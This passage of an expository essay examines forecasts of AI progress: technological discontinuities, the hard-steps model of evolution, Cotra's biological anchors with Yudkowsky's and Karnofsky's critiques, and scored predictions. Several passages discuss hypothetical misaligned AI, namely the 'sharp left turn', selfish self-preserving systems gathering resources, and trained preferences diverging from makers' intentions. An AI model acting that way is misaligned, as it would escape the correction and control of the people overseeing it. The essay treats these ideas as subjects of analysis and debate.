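The researchers measured each jump by how long the earlier trend would have needed to achieve the same progress. In their example, a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. A new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in only five years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

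They examined 38 trends and found large, robust jumps in 12 of them, or 32%. Ten events caused these jumps, including the following.

| Event | What it improved | Size of the jump, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
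| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |

Some of these jumps grew out of steady progress in something else. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) explains that aircraft gained speed and range year by year after 1903. Their speed had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one of them could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, and by then aircraft were far faster than ships. Yudkowsky similarly expects AI to improve gradually below some threshold and have a sudden effect once a system passes it. But Grace notes that in the case of missiles, someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

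Nuclear weapons also involved a threshold, along with a new physical phenomenon and a huge increase in spending. The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depends on the shape of the earlier trend. The jump equals about 400 years of progress when measured against steady exponential growth in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years when measured against the accelerating growth of warships. Forecasters who fit curves to economic growth face the same difficulty.

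The two AI trends in the study contained no jump of even ten years. One was the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. The researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare AlexNet with. Yudkowsky prefers to cite AlphaGo, which played Go far better than earlier programs. A commenter on Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* attributed that leap to a jump in investment rather than in technology.

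### What base rate this gives

The 32% figure is too high as a base rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps. Its researchers collected around 90 suggestions from social media, personal contacts and people responding to a bounty, and also searched for images of abrupt graphs, according to the method page (AI Impacts, 2019). They did not try to draw a fair sample, and they describe the result as at best a loose upper limit.

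Sempere tried to correct for this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He read briefly about each one and judged that 12, or 24%, had made a big jump. He guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or four in 50, which he rounded up to 10%. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had marked nearly all eight as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three, roughly in line with his guess. But his judgements were quick, and he suspected that his interest in the subject made him see jumps too readily.

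He also estimated that technologies which do jump have about a 1% chance of doing so in any year. Over 20 years, that gives a randomly chosen technology a chance of about 2%:

0.10 × (1 − 0.99^20) ≈ 0.02

AI Impacts' own average of one large, robust jump per thousand years of a trend gives about the same answer, although it includes many centuries with hardly any data. Sempere thought AI was more likely to jump than most technologies, so he raised his figures to 30% and 2% a year, which makes the chance over 20 years about 10%. He said he based this adjustment on general forecasting experience and used no formal method.

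These rates measure something narrower than a takeoff, because a trend can jump without an upheaval in society, and vice versa. The Paris Gun fired shells to a record height but was of little military use, and the first transatlantic telegraph was slower than a ship for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Conversely, penicillin produced no jump of ten years or more in the trend for deaths from syphilis.

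Another commenter on Sempere's post objected to the whole exercise, arguing that a historian can make almost any development look continuous with enough archival work, but that large ships still arrived suddenly for the Aztecs. For anyone preparing for AI, whether governments and other institutions will have time to react matters more than whether a specialist could have drawn a smooth line through the data.

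By the usual measures, large jumps in technology are uncommon but not extremely rare. This is better support for Christiano's starting assumption than for a confident prediction that AI will fit it. Sempere acknowledged that his rates might apply only while humans do the research, and Yudkowsky expects the pattern to break when they no longer do.

### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

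The evolution of intelligent life on Earth can't by itself show that it was likely, because of a selection effect like the one in the safety case for particle colliders. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone who asked about its origin would live on a planet where it had evolved. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom identified this effect in 2012 when they examined the argument that intelligence can't be very hard to create, since a blind process produced it in humans.

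Researchers often analyse the evolution of intelligent life with the hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in the 1980s. In his *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), a step towards intelligent life is hard if it is unlikely to happen in the time available. The origin of life and the first complex cell might both be hard steps.

Yudkowsky uses lockpickers to explain a surprising consequence of the model. A great many people each try to open five locks in five hours. Some locks are harder than others, but every lock takes more than five hours on average. The few people who get lucky and open all five spend, on average, about the same time on the harder locks as on the easier ones.

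Suppose, for example, that lock A is equally likely to take anything from 0 to 200 hours to open, and lock B anything from 0 to 20. Someone opens both within two hours. The chance that A took between 1.5 and 1.6 hours is 0.1/200, and the chance that B took between 0.4 and 0.5 hours is 0.1/20, so the chance of both is 1 in 400,000. Swapping the two times gives the same result. Lock A's greater difficulty makes success rarer but doesn't affect how successful people divide their time between the locks.

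Someone on a planet with intelligent life therefore can't tell how hard a step was from how long it took. But hard steps should be spread out over the planet's history, which helps with the argument about chimpanzees. If five of them fell at random over 4.5 billion years, the chance that a given gap between them would be seven million years or less is

1 − (1 − 7/4500)^5 ≈ 0.8%

The evolution of humans from an ape-like ancestor was thus probably not a hard step. Yudkowsky extends this to the path from mouse-like ancestors, which he puts at 50 million years. By the same formula, a gap that short has a probability of about 5%, so he considers a hard step there improbable but not impossible. The selection effect may hide enormous difficulty in the origin of life or of the first animals, but it gives little reason to think the evolution from mouse-like ancestors to humans was harder than it looks.

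Evidence from other species can also help. If a trait evolved independently several times, as eyes did, it can't depend on extraordinary luck once the earlier conditions are in place. Shulman and Bostrom used such cases, and the timing of events on Earth, to look for ways to rescue the argument that intelligence is feasible to build.

There may have been no hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that each major development could occur only once the Earth's surface could support it. On their account, humans appeared late because the environment became suitable late, and life like ours may be probable on planets like this one. If this alternative model is right, the human case is more representative than Carter's model allows.

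A step that was very hard for evolution may not be hard for engineers, who can plan ahead and copy what already exists. They could study a mouse's brain no matter how unlikely mice were to evolve. So the selection effect weakens one argument that advanced AI is feasible, but gives no reason to think it isn't.

### How far machine learning resembles evolution

All of this assumes that evolution is similar enough to machine learning to be a guide to it. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, denied this in a 2023 essay, "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn". The "sharp left turn" is a term from Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new tasks but its good behaviour does not.

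Pope distinguished two kinds of learning. Natural selection changed genes a little in each generation, while each brain learned a great deal within one lifetime. Before there was much culture, nearly everything a person learned was lost when they died. Culture allowed people to pass it on, and progress sped up enormously because it no longer depended on natural selection.

Pope argued that machine learning has no equivalent waste. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors. They save the result and can copy it as often as they like. AI systems already keep what they learn in training, so they can't gain a second time from the change that transformed human life. Pope thought progress could still accelerate if AI systems helped with AI research or sought out useful training data for themselves.

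Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who published a long reply the same year, thought Pope conceded much of the argument by allowing these exceptions. An AI that improves its own training has gained a new way to build on its abilities, as humans did with culture. Language models today also still lose some of what they work out during a task, because it does not usually change the model itself. Pope gives a good reason not to expect an exact repeat of human history, but his title goes too far. The human case is still some evidence that progress can speed up sharply when a fast learner begins to keep what it learns.

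The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks had argued that competition among AI systems would amount to natural selection and would favour selfish ones that preserve themselves and gather resources. In their 2024 paper "The Selfish Machine?", the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that selection can be Darwinian to different degrees. Wolves evolved without anyone choosing which should breed, but people bred dogs for traits they wanted, including docility. Boudry and Friederich argued that AI development is closer to breeding dogs as long as people decide which systems to copy, and that even a ruthless market need not then favour selfishness. They agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems which reproduced without human control could become very dangerous. Predictions about AI based on evolution therefore depend on who does the selecting, which could change.

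In their 2025 book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", Yudkowsky and Soares also use evolution to argue that training a system to achieve one thing can leave it wanting another. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet food supplied energy, and people then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect an AI to acquire preferences that fit its training well enough but diverge from its makers' intentions once it has new options.

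A single example is more useful here, because it is enough to prove that something can happen. It can't establish how often it happens or how far an AI's preferences would stray. Unlike natural selection, developers can choose the training examples, test the system and retrain it if they dislike the result. But they can only test it in situations they can set up. Early humans, for example, couldn't have been tested with sucralose, because it didn't exist yet.

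## Whether evolution can be used to date the arrival of advanced AI

Yudkowsky and his critics mostly used evolution to argue about how suddenly AI might improve, not when it would arrive. Other forecasters have tried to use it to estimate an arrival date. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

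Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train such a system. She first estimated how many arithmetic operations, or FLOP, the training would take with 2020 methods. She then projected how much computation developers could buy each year after that, and how much less they would need as algorithms improved. Her forecast date is the first year in which developers could buy enough computation to train the system.

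### Six estimates from biology

Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so Cotra looked for comparable quantities in biology, which she called anchors. The smallest is the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. If a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and a person takes a billion seconds (32 years) to reach full productivity, the total is about 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000 because AI systems learn much less efficiently than people. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, for example. Cotra still found the result implausibly low. In 2019 DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP, costing roughly $1 million, to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. This anchor implied a large chance that a training run costing between $30 million and $1 billion could already have transformed the world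 economy, and some rich company would probably have paid for one.

Three other anchors start from the size of the brain. Cotra supposed that a transformative system would perform about 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience and have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Existing AI systems need more training examples as they get larger, and extrapolating that pattern gives about 10^13 examples for a system of this size. The total then depends on how long each example lasts:

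training computation = 10^16 × seconds per example × 10^13

This comes to about 4 × 10^32 FLOP if an example lasts an hour, and about 3 × 10^36 if it lasts a year. Cotra called the length of an example the "effective horizon", and it was her biggest source of uncertainty. A system learning to predict the next word finds out almost at once whether it was right, while one learning to run a research project might have to wait months.

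The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched through genomes, which are much shorter than full descriptions of the brains they build, and AI researchers might find a similar shortcut.

The table shows the weight Cotra put on each anchor and the median requirements from Epoch AI's guide to her work. She calculated with whole probability distributions, so the medians for the brain-sized systems are somewhat higher than the formula above gives.

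| Anchor | Training requirement in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized system, examples up to 17 minutes long | 10^32 | 20% |
| Human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized system, examples up to 12 days long | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized system, examples up to 32 years long | 10^37 | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

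### Counting the computation in evolution

The evolution anchor is the computation done by all nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. Cotra put the start about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds, ago.

For the computation done in each of those seconds, she used nematodes, a group of tiny worms. About 10^21 of them are alive at any time, and she assumed that each performs about 10^4 FLOP per second, for a total of 10^25. All the human brains alive today add up to nearly as much, about 7 × 10^24, but for almost all of this history there were no humans. Animals with tiny nervous systems have probably always been numerous, so she treated the average ancestor as something like a nematode:

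10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

Some later accounts give 10^45, but Cotra's own figure is 10^41.

She had good reasons to think that engineers would need far less computation than evolution. By her count, training AlphaStar used less computation than the world's nervous systems do in one second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Evolution was also wasteful. Food and space determined how many animals there were, regardless of how many were needed to find a better brain, and which of them survived often depended on luck.

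Other considerations would raise the figure. The count covers only computation in nervous systems, but rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment. It also assumes that one run would be enough, although the selection effect Shulman and Bostrom described could hide a great many planets where evolution never produced intelligence. Cotra left the estimate at 10^41, partly because it could be too high or too low. She wrote that she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

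Evolution influenced more of the forecast than the evolution anchor's 10% weight suggests. Cotra included very long training examples because natural selection took a generation to test each change to the brain, and AI might have to acquire some of the same abilities. The genome anchor and the brain-sized system with the longest examples both rely on that reasoning, and together they have another 25% of the weight.

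### Where the requirement meets the supply

Cotra's projections of supply were much simpler. As Epoch AI summarises them, the price of computation halves every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the resulting probability of transformative AI as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

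A simplified version shows which inputs matter most. Developers had used about 10^23 FLOP for their largest training runs by 2020. Suppose that "effective computation", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, then grows by the same factor every year. The number of years needed to close a gap is

years = powers of ten in the gap ÷ log10(yearly growth factor)

At 3.6-fold growth, log10(3.6) is 0.556, so a gap of 12 powers of ten takes 12 ÷ 0.556, or about 22 years.

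| Requirement in FLOP | Gap from 2020, in powers of ten | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 (one lifetime) | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 10^35 (near the middle of Cotra's range) | 12 | 22 | 12 |
| 10^41 (evolution) | 18 | 32 | 17 |

The growth rate matters more than the choice between the two larger anchors. At the faster rate, developers reach evolution's total in 17 years, sooner than they reach a requirement a million times smaller at the slower rate. Cotra's full model gives later dates than the column for 3.6-fold growth because it assumes that growth slows and allows for every anchor being too low. Growth has to slow eventually because no company can multiply its spending indefinitely.

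Cotra put most of her effort into estimating how much computation it would take to train advanced AI. Matthew Barnett notes in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that her combined estimate of this requirement spans more than 20 powers of ten, and that she spent relatively little time on prices, spending and algorithms.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach of using evolution to forecast when advanced AI will arrive, though one might expect him to welcome it. His essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, is an imaginary conversation with several generations of forecasters.

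He began with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* was published in 1988. Moravec had studied the retina, the part of the brain whose computations were best understood, and estimated from it that a whole brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

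Yudkowsky argued that the arrival date of advanced AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about making AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of available computing power but almost no information about the other two factors. His estimate of the brain's computing power was evidence about how much computation evolution's design needs, but engineers would use a different design.

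Yudkowsky argued that although a brain runs on about 20 watts, nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People can see that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He thought that they use computation just as differently, and that people take predictions based on the brain's computation seriously only because they know less about how brains and chips compute.

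Yudkowsky had already seen someone on the internet estimate, in about 2006, that evolution took roughly 10^43 operations (he no longer remembered the exact power) and conclude that AGI was a long way off. He thought the figure was absurdly high as an estimate of what AGI would need, because repeating evolution is the method for someone who has no idea how to design a mind, and researchers would learn something in the meantime. He had not foreseen that they would train large neural networks by gradient descent, but he could predict that they would find a method that needed less computation. He could therefore tell that the estimate was too high, but not when AGI would arrive.

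Yudkowsky also objected to the assumption in Cotra's model that better algorithms halve the computing power required every two to three years. At that rate, they would have made AI about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone using 2006 methods should have been able to match any 2021 AI system by using 50 times as much computing power. He thought this was plainly false, because researchers in 2006 could not usefully train networks with many layers, however much computing power they had.

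He also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra had rounded her median to 2050, 30 years after she wrote. The match is a reason to check her adjustable inputs closely, but a sound calculation could also have produced 30 years.

Yudkowsky suggested an improvement for people who insisted on using biology: a scale with evolution's total computation at one end and the computation used by a single brain at the other. A researcher with no understanding of minds would need roughly the first amount to build advanced AI. The requirement falls towards the second as understanding grows, and he estimated that gradient descent had already reduced it by about ten orders of magnitude. He called the ends of the scale "two bad anchors" and warned readers not to use the scale to predict dates.

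He could reject using evolution to date the arrival of advanced AI and still argue from evolution, as he had in 2008, that AI might advance very fast. The amount of computation evolution used depends on how evolution searches, and AI developers search differently. He had objected to Hanson's doubling times for the same reason, since they came from economies run by human brains. He could also learn from an embarrassing forecast he had made in 1999, when, aged 19, he named 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity.

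### Limits instead of a date

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms and still finds the method useful. He agrees that developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI by the brute-force training Cotra describes, that computation is probably not the only obstacle, and that her model omits factors that are sure to matter. Climate modellers try to include everything that could significantly change the temperature, but Cotra does not attempt this for AI.

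Karnofsky uses evolution to judge which dates would be surprising. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford by 2060 to train systems ten times the size of a human brain on very long tasks. They would also have had 40 years to find better methods. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then, and puts the probability that it will have arrived at 50%. By 2100 developers could afford as much computation as all the animals in history have done, and he raises the probability to two in three. He gives a probability of at least 10% for arrival by 2036.

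This argument uses evolution only to estimate an upper limit on the computation needed to develop advanced AI. Engineers need not work the way evolution did. If they use computation at least as efficiently, 10^41 FLOP should be enough, and any good idea will reduce the amount. Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP would be enough.

Yudkowsky doubted that the brute-force method would work. He suspected that a system like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. In that case, the computing power estimated for the method would not be an upper limit on what advanced AI needs. But he had also said that Cotra's date was predictably too late, and his imaginary opponents objected that if the method might fail with any amount of computing power, he could not be so sure that the estimated amount was too high. He admitted there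 was "some justice to that". His revised position was that Cotra's estimate gave very little information about the date, and that he believed, for separate reasons, that AI would arrive sooner.

Karnofsky's limits hold despite most of Yudkowsky's examples, because a method that needs less computation would only bring the date forward. But the limits are very loose. He could sympathise with anyone who put the probability of advanced AI by 2060 at between 25% and 75%, or by 2100 at between one in three and 90%. These ranges are enough to persuade someone who thinks advanced AI is a fantasy to take it seriously, which was his main purpose, but they don't help much with planning for a particular decade.

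### What had held up by 2026

In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate to about 2040, as Sarma and colleagues report. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) checked the original model against later events.

Much of Cotra's forecast had held up. She had expected AI to improve mainly because developers used more computation, and they did. Her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Yudkowsky had expected a new kind of AI to make such calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks no change of that size had happened by 2026, although in about 2024 developers began to get better results by letting systems compute for longer before answering.

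Cotra badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Her model assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match the 2012 program AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test with a clear score. Later research found that efficiency rises much faster on difficult tasks, where many improvements are still available, than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Cotra had written that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and the blogger Nostalgebraist had singled this out as a weakness.

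Davidson, who also made the estimate based on failed trials, published an updated version of Cotra's model in 2023. It allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the inputs of both models with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown about 10.7-fold a year. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version, it gave a date of 2030.

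Most of the correction in the simplified example comes from algorithms. The 10.7-fold growth combines about 3.6 times as much computation each year with algorithms about three times as efficient. (The total Cotra and Davidson had forecast was also 3.6, by coincidence.) For a gap of 12 powers of ten, correcting only the algorithms shortens the wait from 22 years to 13, while correcting only the growth in computation shortens it to 18.

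This partly supports Yudkowsky's complaint that the model allowed too little for new ideas. He had expected a new idea to replace the existing approach, but most of the gain came from many improvements within it. Alexander also credits him with a good argument for an earlier date, which was that either deep learning would succeed soon or researchers would have decades to find something better. But the corrected model no longer fits Platt's law, since 2030 was only four years away when Alexander wrote.

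The model's stated uncertainty was too narrow as well. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had warned that it would be overconfident because it used single values for the growth rates instead of ranges.

### Evolution or the trend in computation

The evolution anchor hardly affected the corrected date, so evolution deserves little credit for it. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. If he keeps only the anchor he considers most plausible, which assumes a brain-sized system that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, the model's dates barely change.

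Replacing the projections of supply, by contrast, changed the answer. Skilled forecasters in a tournament on existential risk made their own predictions of hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that these predictions led to substantially different dates, even with Cotra's estimate of the requirement unchanged.

Fast growth also makes errors in the estimated requirement less important. Each extra power of ten in the requirement delays the date by about 1.8 years at 3.6-fold growth, but by just under a year at 10.7-fold growth. At the faster rate, a 1,000-fold error in the requirement shifts the date by only about three years.

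Biology was still useful, because a trend in computation gives no date without a target, and in 2020 the brain was one of the few clues to that target. Forecasters have continued to use Cotra's estimate because they lack a better one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, takes its central requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP from her report, with a range from 10^33 up to 10^41, the estimate for evolution. Epoch AI has also tried to estimate the requirement without biology. Its "Direct Approach", which Sarma and colleagues describe, bases the estimate on how predictably neural networks improve with more computation. It gives substantially different dates from Cotra's, so the target remains in doubt.

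Nobody has yet tested the target for how much computation transformative AI takes, and only the arrival of such AI could test it. The corrected date of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters expected in 2026, but they had seen the same rapid progress that Crox put into the model, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

If advanced AI does arrive in 2030, the evolution anchor will look like a poor estimate of the computation required. Ten years of growth at 10.7-fold a year from 10^23 FLOP gives about 2 × 10^33 FLOP, about 50 million times less than 10^41. That would put the requirement near Cotra's genome anchor and within the range for a brain-sized system, and it would bear out Yudkowsky's view that counting evolution's computation gives far too high a figure. It would not contradict Karnofsky, who used evolution's total only as an amount that ought to be enough.

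## How the forecasts have fared since 2008

By December 2026 no AI had gone from human ability to far beyond it in a matter of days, and the economy had not begun to double every few weeks. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had expected his main forecast to come true by then, so this is little evidence for or against either forecast. But both men also made smaller predictions that have since been tested, and later forecasters gave probabilities for particular achievements.

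### Scoring the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post, scores the debate. Its author searched about 700 pages of posts, transcripts and essays from 2008 to 2013 for predictions on which strong evidence had since arrived. For each one, the author asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by events. Five predictions seemed fairly easy to judge.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who did better |
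|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, brain emulation or AI? | Emulation, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI project help the others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
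| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |

The author concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson. The score on the five questions was three to two, so changing one verdict would reverse it.

Yudkowsky got only slight credit for expecting AI before emulation because both men had been very unsure about dates. His lead on that question has grown since 2023, as AI has kept improving and nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson misjudged the two technologies, but this doesn't count against his growth series, which doesn't cover what kind of machine would start the next mode. His hopes for Cyc also came from a judgement about technology rather than from a reference class. He had accepted the view of its creator, Douglas Lenat, that AI systems learned slowly because they knew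 so little.

The question of whether AI systems would share what they learned is a better test of reference classes. In 2008 Yudkowsky saw so many incompatible designs at AI conferences that he found it hard to imagine any two of them trading what they had learned. He thought that even systems of the same design would form their own separate concepts, leaving their thoughts "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many styles and then converge, and he cited steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail as styles that had died out. By 2023 most leading systems used one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it could help with text, speech and images alike. Hanson had used a class of past technologies to make a specific prediction about AI, and he was right about the convergence.

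Readers of the post disagreed about how much sharing had followed. Some said that developers still trained most new language models from scratch, because they can't simply transfer what one model has learned to another trained separately. Others pointed out that one model can learn from another's output, and that researchers had cheaply joined language models to image models. One reader thought the author had misunderstood Yudkowsky's claim about improvements. This reader took Yudkowsky to mean what an AI learns about how to think, which a neural network stores in its parameters, rather than a design change that its makers can publish. Rivals can copy a published design much more easily than they can transfer what one network has learned to another.

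Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. The post's author estimates that the computation used in a large training run rose more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, while algorithms became 44 times as efficient on one standard measure. Several readers objected that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips. The later check of Cotra's report found that algorithms and computation had contributed about equally, which is still a much larger role for computation than Yudkowsky expected.

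Yudkowsky had reasoned partly from evolution, arguing that most of the difference between people and chimpanzees lay in the design of their brains. Moravec and Cotra also reasoned from brains but concluded that computing power mattered a great deal. The mistake therefore counts against Yudkowsky's reading of the evidence more than against the use of evolution as evidence.

The author declined to judge who was right about whether AI would need accumulated human knowledge. Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without most of it, and in 2017 he claimed support from AlphaGo Zero, which became better than any human at Go without studying human games. But GPT-4 learned from a large fraction of everything people have written, as Hanson's view would suggest. Developers have since combined the two approaches. Models still begin with human knowledge, but Wiblin (2026) explains in *What the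 hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* that developers now also have them attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce whatever worked. In May 2026 an OpenAI model went beyond existing human knowledge by disproving a well-known conjecture in geometry.

Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2021 that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. He didn't count this in Hanson's favour, because he remembered Hanson expecting AI to need separate training for each subject. He wrote that reality had turned out to be "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". One writer looked for a passage in which Yudkowsky had clearly predicted that simple designs would generalise so well, but could not find one.

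One reader judged Yudkowsky closer to right on how soon AI would arrive and how general it would be, and Hanson closer to right on the importance of computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. Events since 2023 have strengthened both judgements. They have also made Yudkowsky's original scenario of a small team writing a program by hand less likely, because large companies now train AI systems in enormous data centres. How fast those systems might improve themselves is still an open question.

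### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either subject experts or "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports the probabilities each group had given to what later happened in AI.

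| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
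| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. It is unclear whether the outside view is to blame, because the participants' job titles don't show how they reached their numbers. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it cautiously, but some could have studied how neural networks improve, and some experts could simply have extended a line on a graph.

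The participants also overestimated progress in some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually were. A general tendency to expect too little change would not explain these errors.

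Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither did better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. This is good evidence for extrapolating trends over two or three years. It is weaker evidence about upheavals, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and a rule of no change would miss a jump in something like AI test scores.

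The organisers had hoped to learn whose views on long-term dangers deserved more trust, but they found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

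Yudkowsky and Christiano had already disagreed about AI's prospects at the International Mathematical Olympiad in November 2021. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's gold-medal result on 21 July 2025, days after OpenAI announced its own. Only about 8% of human contestants win gold. Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won.

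Christiano had proposed in advance how much this should count. Taking the forecasts as exactly 8% and 16%, Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability, which is worth one bit of evidence:

log2(16/8) = 1

Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have gained much less, because his 92% was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%:

log2(92/84) ≈ 0.13

Christiano first suggested that someone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, or 67% against 33%. He then agreed with a reader that this adjustment was too large, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had studied the question carefully.

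He had also explained beforehand why the bet would be weak evidence about their deeper disagreement. Almost nobody had invested in AI that proves theorems, so there was no trend to extrapolate and no crowded industry in which he would have expected smooth progress. Even so, he wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, a big change given that he described the contest as mostly a test of his intuition about an unfamiliar field.

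The result was a smaller jump than the headlines implied. Epoch AI argued that earlier systems had already been solving problems of about the same difficulty, including a medium-hard one from the 2025 US olympiad. The gold-medal systems solved five of the six problems and failed on the last. Christiano had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem by 2025, so his forecast on that narrower question favoured the correct outcome. In July 2026, AFP reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced that their systems scored 100% on that year's Olympiad.

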